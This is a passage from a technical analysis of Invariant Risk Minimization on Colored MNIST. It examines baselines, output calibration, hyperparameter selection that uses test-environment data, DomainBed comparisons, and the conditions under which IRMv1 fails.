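The grayscale model's accuracy of 73.0 percent corresponds to $a = 0.96$, so it gets the class wrong for one digit in 25. Each such error lowers accuracy by only half as much as it would with clean labels.

The missing two points come from this network and its training, so 73.0 percent isn't the limit for models that ignore color. On Colored Fashion MNIST, a similar task with pictures of clothing, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports 74.8 percent in training and 74.7 percent at test for a grayscale model. Clothing may be easier to sort into two groups than digits, but the result shows that a grayscale model can get very close to 75 percent.

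The released code draws new label flips and colors for each run. The random flips alone should give a model's accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the 10,000 test images and 0.2 points on the 50,000 training images. The grayscale model's standard deviations match these values, so its scores vary about as little as possible. IRM's are roughly five times as large, at 2.5 points on the test set and 0.9 on the training set, probably because the penalty makes the outcome depend on where training starts.

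Arjovsky and colleagues write that the oracle outperforms IRM "only slightly". That is fair next to ERM's 17.1 percent, but the oracle's test accuracy is 6.1 points higher than IRM's, and because of the label noise, this gap reflects a larger difference in how well the two models classify digits. A model that ignored color and matched IRM's 66.9 percent would misclassify about one digit in six.

IRM's network doesn't fully ignore color, however. Its accuracy drops by 3.9 points between training and test, while the grayscale model's drops by only 0.5. We can estimate how much color still matters from the size of the drop, because any fixed rule's accuracy is linear in the color-flip probability $p$, with a slope that depends on how many digits get a prediction that follows their color. If every prediction followed color, accuracy would fall by 75 points as $p$ rose from its training average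 of 0.15 to 0.9. IRM's fell by 3.9, and $3.9/75$ is about 5 percent, so the network's prediction changes with color for roughly one digit in twenty.

The same figures imply that the network is right about 70 percent of the time on the digits where color makes no difference. By the formula above, that means it recognizes the class of about 90 percent of them, compared with 96 percent for the grayscale model. About half of the 6.1-point gap therefore comes from the remaining use of color, and the other half from weaker recognition of digits. (This counts the whole drop as an effect of color. Some of it is probably memorization, so the share due to color may be a bit smaller.)

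The weaker recognition is probably a side effect of the training schedule, because the network gets little better at recognizing digits after the penalty weight jumps.

The caption of the original results table says that IRM "uses only the digit to predict". The numbers better fit the main text's weaker claim that the network "relies less on the color".

### The output curves

Accuracy depends only on whether the network's output $h$ is above or below zero, but invariance requires that, among images with the same output, the share labeled "high" be the same in every environment. Because $h$ is a single number, Arjovsky and colleagues could check this directly by plotting the share of "high" labels against $h$ for each model, with one curve for each environment. The curves of a perfectly invariant model would lie on top of each other.

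The two-bit model gives an idea of what the plot should look like for ERM. Its best pooled predictor under the logistic loss has four possible outputs, and the table shows how often the label is "high" for each.

| Image | Output h | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High digit, red | 2.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Low digit, red | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| High digit, green | −0.64 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
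| Low digit, green | −2.83 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

In both training environments, a higher output goes with a higher share of "high" labels, but the share at a given output differs between the two environments by up to 18 points. In the test environment, positive outputs mostly go with the label "low". The shape rule has only two outputs, 1.10 and −1.10, and the share of "high" labels is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second in all three environments.

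With the real networks, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM came closer to invariance than ERM, both across the two training environments and across all three. This is better evidence for IRM than the accuracy table alone, because a model could score well at test and still have the wrong confidence in each environment. But IRM's curves didn't coincide completely, and they differed most where $h$ is very large or very small.

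They suspect that the cause is sample size. Few images get an extreme output, so a small difference between the training environments is hard to measure there, and hard for any method to remove. They didn't test this explanation, but a rough calculation supports it. If 5 percent of the digits get a prediction that follows color, the network's accuracy differs by only about half a percentage point between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$. With 25,000 images per environment, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.4 points. So even across all the images, the remaining effect of color is barely larger than the noise, and there might be only a few hundred images at the extremes.

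More images might not be enough, because the penalty checks only the overall scale of the outputs in each environment, not whole curves. A network can be overconfident at the extremes and underconfident in the middle, and the two errors can cancel out in that check. Arjovsky and colleagues note that some of the plotted curves have shapes a linear classifier can't produce, and suggest that a penalty for nonlinear classifiers might help.

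In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2021) explains why the linear assumption is attractive. If the relationship between output and label is a simple function, a learner can estimate it from one range of outputs and compare it with the relationship in another environment whose outputs lie in a different range. Without some assumption of this kind, the learner has nothing to compare. He cites Colored MNIST as a case where the assumption fails.

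### Matching distributions within each class

Arjovsky and colleagues concede that Colored MNIST doesn't strictly need IRM. An alternative is class-conditional matching, a method from domain adaptation (adapting a model to data from a new source). IRM tries to equalize the probability of the label given the output across environments, while class-conditional matching tries to equalize the distribution of the output given the label.

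Among images labeled "high", 90 percent are red in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, so a network that used color would have different outputs in the two, and the method would penalize it. In both environments, 75 percent of these images show high digits, so using shape adds no penalty. The method has to compare outputs within each label. About half of all images are red in every environment, so a method that only matched the overall distribution of outputs would not penalize a pure color rule.

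*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves a result that makes this precise. The images with a given label are a mixture of red digits and green digits. The digits themselves have the same distribution in every environment, so only the proportions of the mixture change. Suppose that, within each label, the distribution of some feature differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the training environments. (The measure of difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Between any two environments, the difference is then at most

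$$\frac{\text{largest gap in } p \text{ among all environments}}{\text{largest gap in } p \text{ among the training environments}}\cdot\varepsilon.$$

With $p$ at 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test, the factor is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. Color reaches this limit, since the share of red images among those labeled "high" differs by 10 points between the two training environments and by 80 points between the first training environment and the test. A feature that matches exactly in training also matches at test, but any small mismatch can grow eightfold.

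Class-conditional matching depends on the mix of digits and labels being the same in every environment. Suppose instead that high digits made up half the images in one environment and 80 percent in another, with the same label noise of 0.25. A high digit would still have the label "high" 75 percent of the time in both, so IRM would allow the network to use shape. But among the images labeled "high", the share of high digits would be 75 percent in the first environment and 92 percent in the second, so class-conditional matching would push the network to discard shape.

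Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this is the normal case for a noisy two-class problem in which only the mix of inputs changes. For almost any two mixes, exact class-conditional matching rejects every useful invariant representation. But they didn't include a class-conditional method in the experiment or run a version of Colored MNIST with unequal digit mixes, so only the argument supports their claim that IRM has an advantage over these methods.

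## How were the hyperparameters chosen, and does the result survive without test data?

IRM's published test accuracy of 66.9 percent depends on information from the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tried many random hyperparameter settings and chose among them partly by their accuracy in the test environment. When other researchers chose the settings using training data alone, IRM scored about 10 percent on the reversed colors, the same as ERM.

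These settings are hyperparameters, numbers fixed before training starts, such as the penalty weight λ or the number of units in a layer. The usual way to choose them is to train a network with each candidate setting, measure its accuracy on data held out from training, and keep the setting with the highest accuracy. This works if the held-out data resemble the data the model is later used on, but Colored MNIST is designed so that they don't.

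### The original search

Arjovsky and colleagues don't explain in their paper how they chose the hyperparameters for Colored MNIST, though they do say that in their other experiment, on artificial linear data, they tuned λ on one of the three training environments. Kamath and colleagues, who adapted the original code for their own experiments, give the fullest account. They thank Arjovsky and his three co-authors for discussions, so the account is probably accurate.

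According to Kamath and colleagues, the search drew each setting at random from these ranges:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | 64 to 511 |
| Learning rate | about 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Weight on the squared size of the network's weights | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Step at which the penalty weight jumps | 50 to 250 |
| Penalty weight after the jump | 100 to 1,000,000 |

The published values all lie inside these ranges. The search drew the penalty weight on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 100 and 1,000 was as likely as one between 100,000 and 1,000,000. *Fishr* reports that the search ran 50 trials.

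For each trial, Arjovsky and colleagues took the lowest of the accuracies in the two training environments and the test environment. They kept the trial for which this number was highest. The next table applies this criterion to three simple rules, with and without the test environment.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 (test) | Lowest of all three | Lowest of the two training environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
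| Color | 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Same answer for every image | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the test environment included, no rule can beat shape on worst-case accuracy across environments. At a color-flip probability of $p = 0.5$, color carries no information, so no rule can exceed 75 percent accuracy there. A rule's accuracy is linear in $p$, and 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so any rule that scores above 75 percent at $p = 0.2$ must score below 75 percent at $p = 0.9$. Without the test environment, the same criterion ranks the color rule first.

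Kamath and colleagues also report that Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, and consider this a significant advantage for IRM. The original results table therefore compares tuned IRM with untuned ERM.

The best of 50 trials is likely to be one in which the random seed helped, but this probably inflated IRM's score only slightly, because the published figure is an average over ten runs with fresh label flips and colors. The more serious issue is that the search used results from the test environment to find settings that make the network stop relying on color, and rerunning the best settings doesn't remove that advantage.

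### What held-out training data rewards

Suppose we set the test environment aside and hold out 10,000 of the 50,000 training images to compare settings. On these images, a color rule scores 85 percent and a shape rule 75 percent. Chance moves each score by about 0.4 points, so the comparison will practically always favor the color rule, which is the wrong choice, and holding out more images would make this even more likely.

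We can see how this affects the choice of λ in the two-bit model. For each value of λ, we can compute the squared loss of the best predictor under IRMv1's penalty, both on held-out images from the two training environments and in the test environment.

| λ | Held-out training accuracy | Held-out training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 85% | 0.22 | 10% | 0.99 |
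| 100 | 75% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.33 | 75% | 0.44 |
| 91,000 | 75% | 0.375 | 75% | 0.375 |

The held-out loss rises down the table while the test loss falls. Choosing λ by held-out loss would therefore select λ = 0, which has the highest test loss in the table. At that value the penalty is off, so IRM is the same as ERM.

The same thing would happen with real networks. In Nakano's *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the runs that failed at test because the penalty was too weak had higher training accuracy than the successful ones, so someone who saw only the training environments would have kept the failed runs.

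Pooling the held-out images hides the difference between the two environments, just as it does in training. A better criterion would have to compare accuracy between the environments, since the color rule's accuracy differs between them but the shape rule's does not.

### Holding out a whole environment

With only two training environments, imitating the test by training on one and checking the network on the other fails for two reasons.

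The penalty needs at least two environments to have any effect. In a single environment, the best predictor uses both color and shape and has zero penalty, because otherwise rescaling its outputs would lower the loss. So IRMv1 and ERM have the same solution, and no value of λ favors a predictor that ignores color.

Even if some network ignored color, the check would rank it below one that used color. A color rule learned at $p = 0.1$ scores 80 percent at $p = 0.2$, and one learned at $p = 0.2$ scores 90 percent at $p = 0.1$. The average is 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for shape, the same averages as on held-out training images.

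More environments would solve the first problem, but whether they solve the second depends on their color-flip probabilities $p$. Shape predicts the label better than color only in a held-out environment where $p$ exceeds the label noise of 0.25. With a third training environment at $p = 0.3$, the color rule would score 70 percent there but still average 80 percent over the three, so a criterion based on the average would favor color. A criterion based on the lowest score, which Arjovsky and colleagues used, would favor shape. Their criterion could have worked without test data, but only if color predicted the label less well than shape in some training environment.

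### A hundred random settings

Kamath and colleagues trained ERM and IRMv1 100 times each on the original task, with random hyperparameters from the original ranges and a new training split each time. They compared the two distributions of test loss instead of selecting a setting for each method. They used the squared loss, so the results are comparable with the two-bit model, where the best invariant predictor has a loss of 0.375 and always outputting zero has a loss of 0.5.

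IRMv1 clearly beat ERM, although it didn't quite reach 0.375. This is better evidence for IRM than the original table, because the test environment was not used for selection and both methods were treated the same way.

The search ranges may have been chosen with some knowledge of the answer, though. In the two-bit model, the predictor's decisions switch from color to shape at a λ of about 40, and the search never goes below 100 after the jump, so every random setting is strong enough, at least in this idealized model. But IRM's definition requires exact invariance, which corresponds to an infinite λ, so someone following the theory would also have chosen large values without looking at test data.

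Kamath and colleagues then asked which of the 100 networks a user would pick without the test environment. They ranked the IRMv1 networks by IRMv1's objective on the training environments (the loss plus the penalty) rather than by accuracy, and fixed λ at 1,000,000 so that the scores were comparable. This seems like a fair test, since the objective is supposed to measure how well a network meets IRM's goal. But the network with the best score had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

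Kamath and colleagues don't explain why the objective picks such a bad network, even though in the two-bit model a λ of 1,000,000 makes every color-based rule score far worse than the shape rule. Memorization is a likely cause. A network that outputs the exact label of every training image has zero loss, and its penalty is also zero because no rescaling could improve perfect outputs. It would score better than the shape rule at any λ. Partial memorization can matter too, since a network that memorizes more than the others can have both a lower loss and a lower penalty.

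Sampling noise also matters at such a large λ. It gives the shape rule a small penalty. By a rough calculation, multiplying that penalty by 1,000,000 adds about 7.5 to the rule's score on average, while its summed loss is only 0.75. A predictor that always outputs zero has a total score of 1. Networks can cancel some of the penalty by relying slightly on color, but the ranking will then depend largely on sampling noise.

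### DomainBed's three rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compares three ways of choosing hyperparameters under the same conditions. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who wrote it, also co-wrote the IRM paper. Their benchmark suite, DomainBed, uses each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn as the test environment and trains the network on the other two.

For each method and test environment, DomainBed tries 20 random settings. It splits every environment into 80 percent for training and final evaluation and 20 percent for choosing settings. The three selection rules work as follows:

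- Training-environment selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the held-out 20 percent of the training environments, pooled together.
- Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation trains a model with each training environment held out in turn, averages the accuracies on the held-out environments, and retrains the best setting on all the training environments.
- Test-environment selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the held-out 20 percent of the test environment. Each method gets only 20 looks at this data, one per setting, and has to use the network as it stands at the end of training.

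Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole procedure three times with new random choices. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent from their July 2020 preprint.

| Selection rule | Method | Test on p = 0.1 | Test on p = 0.2 | Test on p = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-environment | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
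| Leave-one-environment-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test-environment | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test-environment | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The column for $p = 0.9$ corresponds to the original task. With training-environment selection, IRM, ERM and the other seven methods in the preprint all score within half a point of a pure color rule. With test-environment selection, IRM reaches 65.2 percent, close to the original 66.9, even though DomainBed uses a different network (a small convolutional one) and larger images. So IRM's original result can be reproduced, but only if test data guide the choice of settings.

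Test data also raises ERM's score, from 10 to 30 percent. The original ERM score was 17.1 percent, so careful tuning might have raised it by 10 or 15 points, which would have left most of IRM's lead of nearly 50 points intact. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the untuned baseline was a minor problem.

The 10.0 for ERM is also closer than the original 17.1 to the 10 percent that the ideal color rule would score. Memorizing individual training images doesn't help on held-out ones, so training-environment selection tends to discard networks that memorize a lot. If memorization pushed the original score above 10 percent, this selection method would explain the difference.

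#### Why an average of 52 is misleading

The other two columns are much easier tests. When the test environment has $p = 0.1$, the network trains on $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$. Color predicts opposite labels in these two environments, and in the pooled data it disagrees with the label 55 percent of the time. When the test environment has $p = 0.2$, the training values are 0.1 and 0.9, which average exactly 0.5, so a color rule would do no better than guessing. Ordinary training (ERM) then relies on shape without any penalty and gets about 73 percent, close to the limit of 75.

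The average of 52 percent combines two scores near the maximum with one as bad as the color rule's. It resembles random guessing on a task with two classes, but no network in the row scored anywhere near 52. The average also hides most of a method's success, because only one of the three columns can show it. Under test-environment selection, IRM leads ERM by 35.2 points at $p = 0.9$ but by 11.7 points on average.

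Leave-one-environment-out gives an even stranger average of 34 to 36 percent, because ERM and IRM now fail on the easy columns too. The preprint doesn't discuss this, but the color-flip probabilities may explain it. Suppose the test environment has $p = 0.1$. Cross-validation then trains one network on $p = 0.2$ alone, which learns to follow color and gets about 10 percent right on $p = 0.9$. It trains another on $p = 0.9$ alone, which learns the reversed rule and gets about 20 percent right on $p = 0.2$. A network that has learned almost nothing scores 50 percent in both checks, so cross-validation prefers it. We would expect the scores of 46 to 50 percent if cross-validation mostly picked networks like this, for instance from very early in training.

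### Is a method without a selection rule complete?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the network, because any parameter of a model could be called a hyperparameter. Choosing them by test accuracy therefore means learning from the test environment. In the extreme case, one could call every parameter a hyperparameter and train on the test data. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

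The case for test-environment selection is that it lets us ask whether a training objective can produce a model that ignores color at all, separately from whether a user could find that model without test data. Otherwise, we might reject a good objective just because nobody has yet found a way to tune it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly agree. They allow that incomplete methods can be useful stepping stones, and they report results with test-environment selection. But they say researchers who do this should label the results clearly and limit access to the test data.

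DomainBed's results show that IRM's penalty contributes something that test-environment selection can't. Both methods were evaluated on the test data 20 times, and ERM's best network still scored only 30 percent. Selection can only choose among the networks that training produced, and none of ERM's relied mainly on shape.

The limit of 20 looks at the test environment protects less in Colored MNIST than it would elsewhere, because the main thing to learn is whether to rely on color or shape. That is a single bit, and one look is enough to reveal it. Picking one setting out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits of information, which would matter little in other tasks with thousands of test images.

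This matters because Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to show that the difference between two training environments is enough to expose color as unreliable, but they used a third environment to help set how strongly the network should respond to that difference. Kamath and colleagues' experiment with random settings shows that the response isn't limited to one lucky value of λ. It doesn't show that a user could tell a good network from a bad one afterwards, and the attempt to tell them apart with IRMv1's objective failed.

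The underlying dispute is over what a user may assume about the test data, since every selection rule assumes something. Training-environment selection assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Leave-one-environment-out assumes that all the environments, including the test one, are drawn from a common distribution of environments. Colored MNIST violates both assumptions, because nobody who had seen only color-flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 would expect the next to be 0.9. A rule that works here has to allow for a reversal of the color link, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that assumptions of this kind can't be tested in advance.

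As for λ, Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no known principled approach for choosing it.

### Other ways to choose

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* lists several alternatives from the literature. Krueger and colleagues suggested tuning on a separate dataset whose test environments are available, then reusing the settings. For Colored MNIST, one could tune on the version with pictures of clothing and then train on the digits. This keeps the digits' test environment out of the search, but it works only if the two datasets are closely enough related, which one has to know in advance.

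Another option is to make repeated use of test data safer with differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much can be learned from a published statistic. Random noise is added to each reported accuracy, so a researcher learns less from each look. This would hardly help on Colored MNIST, because noise large enough to hide the difference between 10 and 75 percent would make the reported accuracies useless for choosing anything.

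Albuquerque and colleagues proposed selecting hyperparameters by a method's own loss, which often includes its penalty. The experiment by Kamath and colleagues gives reason for caution about this approach, but they computed the objective on the training environments with a very large λ. Computing it on held-out images, which the network can't have memorized, might work better.

A calculation in the two-bit model, with 5,000 held-out images from each training environment, gives some support for this. ERM's best predictor has a summed loss of 0.44 and a penalty of about 0.0036. The shape rule has a summed loss of 0.75 and an average penalty of about 0.000075, which comes from chance differences between the two samples. With a λ of 1,000, the total is about 4.0 for ERM's predictor, 0.83 for the shape rule and 1.0 for always outputting zero, so choosing the lowest total selects the shape rule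 without any test data.

The ranking depends on the criterion's λ, which is a new hyperparameter. Below about 90, ERM's predictor ranks first, and above about 3,300, chance alone typically puts the constant predictor ahead of the shape rule. The range between these values is wide, but we can calculate it only because we know the label noise and the color-flip probabilities.

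## What happens when the numbers in the task are changed?

IRM's lead of almost 50 points over ERM depends on the numbers in the original task. The lead shrinks or disappears when the labels are less noisy, when color predicts them less well, or when the two training environments are too similar. In one setting, IRMv1 should in theory do worse than ERM.

### Label noise

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, varied the label noise to find out when their method, which infers the environments from pooled data, would work. They kept the color-flip probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. At every noise level they used IRM's original hyperparameters, which were chosen for a noise of 0.25. At that level, ERM scored 13.8 percent on the test environment, IRM 65.5 percent and the grayscale model 72.6 percent.

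With label noise below 0.1, ERM performed well. Between 0.1 and 0.2 it did worse than IRM, and above 0.2 it learned to rely on color and failed.

In the two-bit model, the best pooled predictor switches from shape to color abruptly at a noise of 0.15, the average color-flip probability. Real networks switch more gradually, probably because they aren't equally sure of every digit. Suppose the shape of a green digit tells the network that it is high with probability $q$. With label noise $\theta$, the label is then "high" with probability $\theta+(1-2\theta)\,q$, going by shape alone. Color points to "low" and is right 85 percent of the time in the pooled data, so the best guess is "high" only if

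$$q > \frac{0.85-\theta}{1-2\theta}.$$

Without label noise, the network should predict against the color only if it gives the digit's class a probability of at least 85 percent. That threshold rises to 94 percent with label noise of 0.1 and to 100 percent at 0.15. As the noise rises toward 0.15, the network relies on color for more of the unclear digits, and nearly all of those predictions are wrong at test.

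In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) built Extended ColoredMNIST, a family of tasks in which they could change every number used to generate the data. The table gives their mean test accuracy over ten runs, in percent, for the original numbers and for two settings in which shape predicts the label better than color does. The test environment always has $p = 0.9$.

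| Label noise | Color-flip probabilities in training | ERM | IRMv1 | Grayscale model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 and 0.45 | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| 0 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

Without label noise, ERM beats IRMv1 by 1.7 points, even though IRMv1 trained for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 500. Neither matches the grayscale model, so color still hurts performance somewhat, and the IRMv1 penalty doesn't prevent this. Choe and colleagues suggest that shape is such a strong signal here that the difference between the environments is too small for IRMv1 to exploit.

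A simpler reason may be that both networks classify more than 98 percent of the training images correctly, so rescaling their outputs can't improve them much. The penalty is therefore close to zero whether the network recognized the difficult digits by their shape or guessed them from their color.

### A weaker color link

The middle row of the table is probably closer to most real data than the original task, since spurious features are often weaker than the real ones. In that row, color agrees with the label only 60 percent of the time on average, and the best pooled predictor in the two-bit model follows shape. ERM still scored ten points lower than the grayscale model. When the network decides a digit by color, it is right 10 percent of the time at test instead of about 75 percent, so a ten-point loss means that color decided roughly 15 percent of the digits. That seems like too many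 for unclear handwriting alone to explain. ERM's training accuracy was 81.5 percent, above the 75 percent maximum for any general rule, so memorization probably also played a part.

IRMv1 matched the grayscale model in this setting, so the penalty can help even when ERM already classifies most images by shape, provided the labels are noisy.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* applied the same idea to intensive care records. The researchers added an artificial feature to the patients' data, which they made by flipping the label with a certain probability, as Colored MNIST does for its colors. The three training environments had flip probabilities 0.1 apart, with an average of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and the test environment had a flip probability of 0.9. Across their experiments, some methods were marginally better than ERM in a few realistic scenarios, but only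 when the spurious feature was strongly linked to the label. At an average of 0.5, the feature carries no information about the label in the pooled data, so using it would do little to reduce ERM's training error.

### The gap between the training environments

Choe and colleagues tested how much the two training environments have to differ for IRMv1 to work. They kept the average color-flip probability at 0.2 and increased the gap between the two environments' probabilities in steps.

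IRMv1 did better than ERM at any nonzero gap, but it needed a gap of at least 0.05 to score above 50 percent. Its accuracy kept rising with the gap and eventually came close to the grayscale model's, which was 70.6 percent in this experiment.

In the two-bit model, if the two environments' color-flip probabilities average 0.2, the best color rule outputs $\pm 0.6$. If those probabilities differ by a gap $g$, the rule's derivatives in the two environments are $-0.6g$ and $+0.6g$, so its summed penalty is $0.72\,g^2$. Halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter. The color rule's loss is 0.11 lower than the shape rule's, so for the shape rule to have the lower penalized loss, the penalty weight λ has to exceed about 15 when the gap is 0.1 and about 61 when it is 0.05.

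Choe and colleagues used a λ of 10,000, which is far more than this requires, so their networks must do poorly at small gaps for another reason. Sampling noise is a likely one. When the gap is halved, a network can use color for about twice as many digits while the effect stays hidden among chance differences between the environments. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 50 percent, since the evidence against a pure color rule is clear at a gap of 0.05 with 25,000 images per environment.

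### When the stable feature isn't quite stable

In real data, even the feature we want a model to use may not relate to the label in exactly the same way in every environment. Choe and colleagues tested this by giving the two training environments different amounts of label noise, averaging 0.25. They kept the color-flip probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2 and the test label noise at 0.25.

With equal label noise, IRMv1 scored 66.2 percent at test. With a difference of 0.05 in label noise it scored 70.4 percent, and Choe and colleagues don't explain the increase. At a difference of 0.1 it scored about 50 percent, and with larger differences it fell toward ERM's accuracy. So IRMv1 tolerates some variation in the link between shape and label, but once that link varies more than the link between color and label, the penalty favors color, which is the wrong feature.

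The score of 50 percent occurs exactly where shape and color vary by the same amount. Choe and colleagues suggest that the network either discards both features or gives them equal weight. In the two-bit model, both can happen, depending on which environment gets the noisier labels. (The calculation uses the squared loss and assumes that the rule treats low and high digits symmetrically.)

- If the environment with the less reliable color also has the noisier labels, the only rules with zero penalty output zero or something very close to it for every image. The network would learn nothing useful.
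- If the other environment has the noisier labels, one useful rule has zero penalty. It gives shape a weight of 0.48 and color a weight of 0.40, so its output is 0.88 when the two agree and only 0.08 when they conflict.

In the second case, shape has a slight advantage in theory, but an output of 0.08 is so close to zero that small errors in training could easily change the decision.

### More environments and more classes

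More training environments didn't improve IRMv1's test accuracy. Choe and colleagues divided the same 50,000 images among 2, 3, 5 or 10 environments, with color-flip probabilities spread between 0.1 and 0.3. IRMv1's test accuracy was 70.1, 69.6, 68.3 and 68.4 percent, respectively, and 68.5 percent with five environments whose flip probabilities were unevenly spaced. ERM's was 28.5 percent with two environments.

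The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, so it isn't clear that accuracy falls. If it does, Choe and colleagues suspect the cause is that the environments are harder to tell apart, because the range stays at 0.1 to 0.3 and the average gap between environments shrinks. Another possible cause is that ten environments have only 5,000 images each, which makes every derivative in the penalty noisier.

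They also increased the number of classes, with one color and one input channel for each class. With five classes, each class contains two digits, and with ten, each digit is its own class.

| Classes | Random guessing | ERM, training | ERM, test | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, test | Grayscale model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 89.1 | 19.6 | 71.4 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 95.2 | 41.0 | 82.2 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
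| 10 | 10 | 92.6 | 39.2 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |

IRMv1 still beats ERM by about 20 points with five or ten classes, but its gap to the grayscale model grows from 4 points to 13. Its training accuracy also rises above 80 percent, more than the 75 percent that shape allows, so the network either still uses color or memorizes labels. With several classes, the classifier $w$ has one number per class, and the penalty sums the squared derivatives for all of them. Choe and colleagues think this sum may be less effective with more classes, perhaps because it doesn't adjust the scale of each class separately.

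### When shape is the stronger signal

Kamath and colleagues found a setting in which IRMv1 should do worse than ERM even with unlimited data. They lowered the label noise to 0.1 and set the color-flip probabilities in training to 0.2 and 0.25, so shape predicts the label better than color in both environments. The table gives the squared loss in the two-bit model for ERM's predictor, the shape rule, and the predictor that IRMv1 prefers when λ is very large.

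| Environment | ERM | Shape rule | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, p = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, p = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, p = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 favors a rule that relies on color more than ERM's predictor does. That rule outputs 0.29 for a green high digit, compared with 0.45 for ERM and 0.8 for the shape rule. Increasing λ makes the problem worse here because it steadily moves the solution from ERM's predictor toward this rule.

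The problem comes from replacing IRM with IRMv1, a version that a network can be trained on. In the two-bit model, only the shape rule and the constant predictor satisfy IRM's original constraint. IRMv1 checks only the overall scale of the outputs, and more rules satisfy this weaker condition.

#### Where the extra solutions come from

Léon Bottou, one of the IRM paper's authors, sent Kamath and colleagues a short derivation of these rules. Write the digit class and the color as $x_1$ and $x_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and consider rules of the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Let $a=1-2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the label noise, and $b=1-2p$. The penalty is zero in an environment if

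$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab = w_1a+w_2b.$$

Only $b$ differs between the two training environments. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2w_1w_2\,a=w_2$, which has two kinds of solution. Either $w_2=0$, which gives the shape rule and the constant predictor, or $w_1=1/(2a)$, and then

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

The square root exists only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means label noise below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original task has label noise of 0.25, so it has no extra solutions of this form, and IRMv1 favors the shape rule. With label noise of 0.1, an extra solution has weights of 0.63 for shape and 0.33 for color.

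The next table shows how this mixed rule passes the check. It compares the rule's outputs for high digits with the average label of the same images, which the outputs should equal.

| Image | Output of the mixed rule | Average label, p = 0.2 | Average label, p = 0.25 | Average label, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High digit, red | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| High digit, green | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

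In both training environments, the rule is slightly overconfident about red high digits and underconfident about green ones. The two errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero. They also cancel at test, even though the rule then makes near-certain predictions for images whose labels are evenly split.

For the same reason, more environments of this kind don't help. A rule with zero penalty at two values of $p$ has zero penalty at all of them, so adding environments doesn't eliminate any more rules. IRMv1 then chooses among the remaining rules by their training loss, and the mixed rule has a lower loss than the shape rule whenever the average $p$ is below about 0.28. Extra environments would change the choice only if they raised the average above that value.

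The same problem occurs with the original color-flip probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, when the label noise is lower. By the formulas above, the IRMv1 objective with a very large λ is lower for a mixed rule than for the shape rule if the label noise is between about 0.05 and 0.146. An accuracy sweep like the one by Creager and colleagues wouldn't show this. The mixed rule always gives shape more weight than color, so it makes the same decisions as the shape rule and only its confidence is wrong.

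With the logistic loss, which the original network uses, Kamath and colleagues found the extra solutions over a narrower range, for label noise below about 0.077. Their example has label noise of 0.05 and color-flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2.

#### What trained networks did

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on actual colored digits with a label noise of 0.1 and color-flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, running each method 100 times with random hyperparameters, as they had on the original task. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 lost the clear advantage it had on the original task but wasn't worse than ERM, as the calculation predicts. For each method, the network with the best training objective had about the same test loss as a predictor that always outputs zero.

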